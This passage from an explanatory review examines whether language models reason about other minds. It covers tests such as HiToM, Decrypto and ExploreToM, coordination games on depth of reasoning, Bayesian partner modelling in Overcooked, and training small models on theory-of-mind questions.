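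Another change points to the design of the test. Each HiToM question lists 15 possible locations. Without the list, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Judging from the transcripts, reasoning models often worked backwards from the options and looked for a way to justify each one, instead of following the story. The stories and the beliefs in them hadn't changed, so a good part of the reasoning models' trouble came from the answer format. (Shorter replies could again explain some of the gain.)

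Reasoning seems to help on altered false-belief stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested a Claude model on 14 new items based on Ullman's alterations. The model scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. On ordinary Sally and Anne stories, it got a perfect score either way.

In one item that Claude got wrong without reasoning, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label "nike shoes" himself. Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes. Jake knows it contains toys, because he has just put them there, and Claude immediately corrected itself when the researchers asked why it had given that answer. It could evidently make the inference but didn't do so reliably at the first attempt. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps mostly by making a model more likely to find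 a solution it was already capable of finding.

All the models tested, including GPT-5 at high effort, did badly on the same four items. In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But Adu should be able to see the flower on coming home, just as Ullman's cat is visible on top of its containers. Longer reasoning didn't help here because the model misunderstood the layout of the room and reasoned carefully from that mistake. With only 14 items, though, the difference between 10 and 7 is suggestive at best.

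### Decrypto

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game in which a player must choose words for one listener while another listens in. Stories can't show whether reasoning helps a model do this. In the game, Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. On each turn, Alice draws a code such as 2-3-4 and gives a hint for the keyword each digit refers to, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob, who knows the keywords, and Eve, who doesn't, each guess the code, and then everyone sees the answer. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two right ones by Eve, and win if they survive eight turns.

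Once Eve has seen "lightning" and "Zeus" stand for 3, any further hint about storms reveals that digit to her. Alice therefore needs a hint that Bob will connect with thunder but Eve won't connect with the earlier hints. The game involves no arithmetic, maps or moving objects, so difficulty with those can't explain a model's poor play.

The simple baselines are programs built on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. As Alice, the program picks a hint at random from the 16 words closest to the keyword. As Bob, it matches each hint to the nearest keyword. Pairs of these programs beat every pair of language models in the main comparison, but two copies with the same embedding have the advantage of identical word associations. When the programs may choose from a wider range of hints, two with different embeddings can hardly cooperate. For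 example, the 50th closest word to "fire" in one embedding is "oil", which isn't among the closest thousand in the other.

For a fairer comparison, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B, which took the role of Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints, but with a program or model in place of the person who had played Bob.

| Who decoded the human hints | Games won | Wrong guesses over ten games (maximum 20) | Average turns survived |
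|---|---|---|---|
| The original human partner | 40% | 11 | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 18.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 17.3 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 18.7 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Word-embedding programs | 0% | 20 | 2.7 to 3.1 |

The embedding programs lost every game, so their success with each other had little to do with understanding a partner. People did best, but Alice had written her hints for her human partner, and ten games is a small sample. Among the language models, the two reasoning models won most often and were also the best at playing Eve against the human teams.

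The belief tests gave a different ranking. In the first, the researchers asked Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them and asked what she had thought before, or what a second eavesdropper would think. This copies an experiment in which children find pencils in a sweet box and have to say what they expected before it was opened. Most models passed the lenient version, in which any answer other than the real keywords counted as correct. In the strict version, the answer had to match the earlier guess, and no model scored more than 10%.

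In the second test, Alice had to predict what Eve would guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B nearly always predicted that Eve would crack the code, but she did so on about 52% of turns. They predicted it even on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. Stressing in the prompt that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference. This makes the failure more worrying than most of those on SimpleToM, where a similar reminder helped a great deal. A model that really expected Eve to crack the code should also have chosen different hints.

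According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark*, leading reasoning models are "significantly worse at those tasks than their older counterparts". The older model is Llama 3.1 70B, and the newer ones include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama came out ahead, but only slightly on the lenient belief tests. On the prediction test, it predicted less often that Eve would succeed, but it was also the least accurate at predicting her guesses. Neither figure is a good measure alone, since a model that always predicts success will be right about half the time without taking Eve into account.

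Llama also comes from a different company and isn't an earlier version of either reasoning model. The results therefore show that some reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 confused their own knowledge with an opponent's, but not that reasoning caused the confusion. They also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Reasoning one step too far

Even correct reasoning about a partner can make a pair do worse. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, show this with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose A or B without talking. Both earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A. What an agent does next depends on how deeply it reasons:

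- At depth 0, it reacts only to its partner's last move. The partner chose A, so it switches to B.
- At depth 1, it assumes that its partner reasons at depth 0 and will switch to B, so it stays with A.
- At depth 2, it assumes that its partner reasons at depth 1 and will stay with A, so it switches to B.

An agent at depth 0 chooses B and one at depth 1 chooses A, and they score in every round. If the second agent reasons one step further, to depth 2, both switch to B, then both switch back to A in the next round, and they never score. The depth-2 agent has prepared for a more sophisticated partner than the one it has, though its logic is sound. Two agents at depth 1 also fail, because each stays put and waits for the other to move.

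The researchers built agents of each depth from Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on this game, on two small grids where agents have to reach their targets without blocking each other, and on a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. They also built an adaptive agent that tries to work out its partner's depth. It imagines three partners, one at each depth, and predicts a move for each. Every imagined partner has a weight, which falls when its prediction turns out wrong:

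$$w_k \leftarrow w_k\, e^{-\ell_k}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is 1 if the partner imagined at depth $k$ predicted the wrong move and 0 if it predicted the right one, so each error cuts the weight to about 37% of its previous value. The agent picks one of the three predictions at random, favoring those with higher weights, and chooses the move that goes best with it. A simpler version always uses the prediction of the imagined partner that has made the fewest errors.

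| Pair | A or B game: points (maximum 75) | First grid: steps | Second grid: steps | Overcooked: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed depths that don't fit | 0 | 23–30 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Fixed depths one step apart | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Adaptive agent with a fixed partner | 70–73 | 6–8 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
| Two adaptive agents | 68 | 8 | 9 | 51 |
| Two agents of the simpler version | 0 | 21 | 27 | 51 |

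Lower numbers are better in the last three columns, where a pair that never finished counts as 30 steps on the grids and 100 in Overcooked. The adaptive agent came close to the well-matched pairs on all four tasks. Two copies of the simpler version failed in the A or B game, probably because they revised their estimates of each other at the same time and in the same way. A little randomness prevented this.

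This experiment helps identify the cause because only the depth of reasoning changed, while the language model stayed the same. Changing the depth alone took a pair from a perfect score to zero, so more reasoning about a partner isn't always better. Something similar may have happened when GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro interpreted the same Hanabi hint differently. But the researchers imposed the depths, and nothing suggests that language models normally reason at one fixed depth. The tasks also suit the argument unusually well. With three options instead of two and more randomness in the agents' choices, most badly matched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and one well-matched pair scored only 46.5. Agents that could talk wouldn't need to predict each other's choices this way, since one could say "I'll take A".

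### A partner model outside the language model

An agent can know what its partner is doing and still carry on with a plan that no longer makes sense. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, tried to fix this with a small statistical program that runs beside the language model. In their Overcooked kitchens, the language model picks a job, such as chopping or washing up, and simpler software carries out the individual steps. Meanwhile the program estimates which job the partner is doing:

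$$b_t(\psi) \propto b_{t'}(\psi) \prod_{l=t'+1}^{t} \pi(a_l \mid \psi)$$

Here $b_{t'}(\psi)$ is the earlier probability that the partner is doing job $\psi$, and $\pi(a_l \mid \psi)$ is how likely someone doing that job is to make the move $a_l$ that the partner made. Suppose the program gives a 70% probability to fetching rice and 30% to washing up. The partner then steps towards the sink, which someone washing up would do 80% of the time and someone fetching rice 10% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.07 for rice and 0.24 for washing up, and dividing 0.24 by their sum gives a new estimate of about 77% for washing up.

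The program also controls when the language model reasons again. It interrupts the current job only if the partner's latest moves were unlikely under an estimate that had been confident and stable until then. It waits a while after each interruption before allowing another, so that the agent doesn't keep switching plans.

Goel and colleagues compared this agent with ProAgent, an earlier system in which a language model also plans and reasons about its partner. The table gives averages over partners with different habits in three kitchens. In the last kitchen, neither cook can finish the work alone.

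| Measure | Agent | Open kitchen | Ring kitchen | Forced coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's job identified correctly | ProAgent | 78% | 71% | 60% |
| | Bayesian agent | 79% | 71% | 61% |
| Job identified, but own job didn't fit it | ProAgent | 41% | 38% | 47% |
| | Bayesian agent | 20% | 28% | 42% |
| Both agents doing the same job | ProAgent | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| | Bayesian agent | 15% | 23% | 37% |

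The Bayesian agent was about as good at identifying what its partner was doing but better at acting on it, especially in the open kitchen. This makes the comparison an unusually direct test of the gap between literal theory of mind (knowing what a partner is doing) and functional theory of mind (acting on that knowledge).

The researchers then tested the two uses of the estimate separately. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent averaged 1,080 points without either use. Including the estimate in the language model's prompt raised this to 1,190, using it only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. So telling the model about its partner helped less than making it reconsider at the right moment. Scores varied widely between games, and the four versions ranked differently with some other partners, so the exact gains are uncertain.

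Interrupting the agent every ten steps, whatever the partner was doing, scored almost as well in the same setting (1,490 points) but took 43 new plans per game instead of two. The Bayesian estimate therefore mostly reduces computation. The improvement in play comes from letting the agent revise a plan halfway through, and much of the original failure probably came from agents that didn't reconsider their plans while carrying them out.

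Even with this help, the language model is not a good planner. Programs trained for cooperation still did better in most settings, and the Bayesian agent scored almost nothing in the forced-coordination kitchen. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 changed little. The researchers also wrote the list of possible jobs by hand, and writing such a list would be much harder for an office or a shared code library than for a kitchen.

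Extra computation can help if an agent uses it to try out moves. In Jing, Li and colleagues' *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (2026), one small language model predicts the partner's moves from examples of its past behavior, and another predicts what will happen next. The agent simulates several possible futures for each available move and picks the move with the best average result. In Overcooked, its coordination kept improving as it ran more simulations. This method differs from o3's longer reasoning on HiToM because the agent compares the consequences of its moves instead of writing one long argument. In the household tasks, by contrast, a single prediction of the partner's next action usually made agents do worse.

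### Training on generated stories

If models lack practice in reasoning about other minds, researchers should be able to supply it, but published test sets are small and repetitive. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a system that generates new stories automatically. A language model suggests a setting, characters and objects. A program then strings together actions, such as leaving a room, salting an apple or telling someone a secret, and tracks what each character knows after each one. It can also have a character watch in secret or get distracted by a phone, so that the others are wrong about who saw what. The correct answers come from the program's records, so they are more reliable than answers written by a language model.

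The system searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It scores each unfinished story by the model's accuracy on it so far, plus an estimate of how hard it will be to meet the user's requirements, such as a certain number of characters, and continues the stories with the lowest scores. For some combinations of actions, Llama 3.1 70B got 0% of the first-order questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. These figures come from stories chosen to be hard for each model, so they don't show how often the models fail in general. On some other combinations, both got about three quarters right.

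Sclar and colleagues also found that models often lose track of plain facts, such as where an object is. Some apparent failures of theory of mind therefore come from losing track of facts, as in Hanabi.

After training on these stories, Llama 3.1 8B improved by 27 percentage points on ToMi, the older set of stories like Sally's. The researchers didn't write ToMi, but its stories also consist of people entering rooms, leaving them and moving things between containers. Sclar and colleagues say their own stories cover everything in such tests and more.

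Decrypto is a harder test because the model has to use what it has learned. Lupu and colleagues had both the trained model, ExploreToM-8B, and the original Llama 3.1 8B play it. Both lost every game when they decoded human hints, with the trained model lasting 2.5 turns on average and the original 3.0. As Eve, the trained model cracked 4.0 codes over ten games and the original cracked 6.3. These differences are small and could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped.

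### Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind questions

DeepSeek-R1 learned to solve mathematics problems partly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Two groups used the same method to train small Qwen2.5 models on theory of mind. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for formatting its reply correctly. The researchers trained separate copies on different test sets, then evaluated each copy on all of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns are for tests that no copy was trained on.

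| Training questions | HiToM | FANToM, two options | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| HiToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM, two options | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | 37.1 | 14.5 | 85.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| All three | 81.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 41.8 |

Each copy improved greatly on the questions it was trained on and hardly at all on anything else. The clearest example is FANToM, which asks about the same conversations in two formats. One gives the model two options, and the other asks it to list the people who know something. A model that can track who heard what should be able to do both. Training raised the score on the two-option questions from 27% to about 92% but left the score on the list questions unchanged. The starting score was also well below chance, so part of the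 gain may have come from correcting a tendency to pick the wrong option.

The HiToM results also cast doubt on what the model learned. After training on first- to third-order questions, it got 73.3% of first-order questions right, 77.5% of second-order, 86.7% of third-order and 94.2% of fourth-order, which it hadn't been trained on. Before training, it had mostly done worse on deeper questions, as people do. A model trained only on fourth-order questions fell from 65.8% to 35.0% on first-order ones. Anyone who can follow four nested beliefs should be able to follow one, so the stories probably come from a template, and the model found a pattern in it that predicts the answer better as the questions get deeper. Sarangi and Salam didn't identify the pattern.

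*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer. After training on HiToM-style and ExploreToM stories, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, which wasn't used in the training. The two papers probably disagree because they tested transfer on different benchmarks. ToMi is close to the training stories, while OpenToM has longer narratives and asks different kinds of questions, such as how full a character thinks a container is.

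Lu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with plain fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers. On fourth-order questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.8% to 82.8% with reinforcement learning and to 94.0% with fine-tuning. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 23.8% to 88.2% with fine-tuning. Models trained only to give answers matched or beat most of those trained to reason first.

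The smaller models' reasoning also became much shorter during reinforcement learning. The replies of one model with 1.5 billion parameters shrank by 88%, while its HiToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. The larger models kept writing out who had seen what, and one model's reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini answer the same questions even after the researchers removed the conclusion. Some of the larger models may therefore have learned to track beliefs properly, but it's impossible to tell which ones from the test scores, because the smallest models did nearly as well with almost no visible reasoning.

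These training results are better evidence about the tests than about why models fail with partners. A high score after training shows that the questions have a pattern a small model can learn, and neither group tested whether its models cooperated better. By contrast, rewarding Qwen3-4B for good Hanabi moves improved its play and led to a modest gain in another cooperative game.
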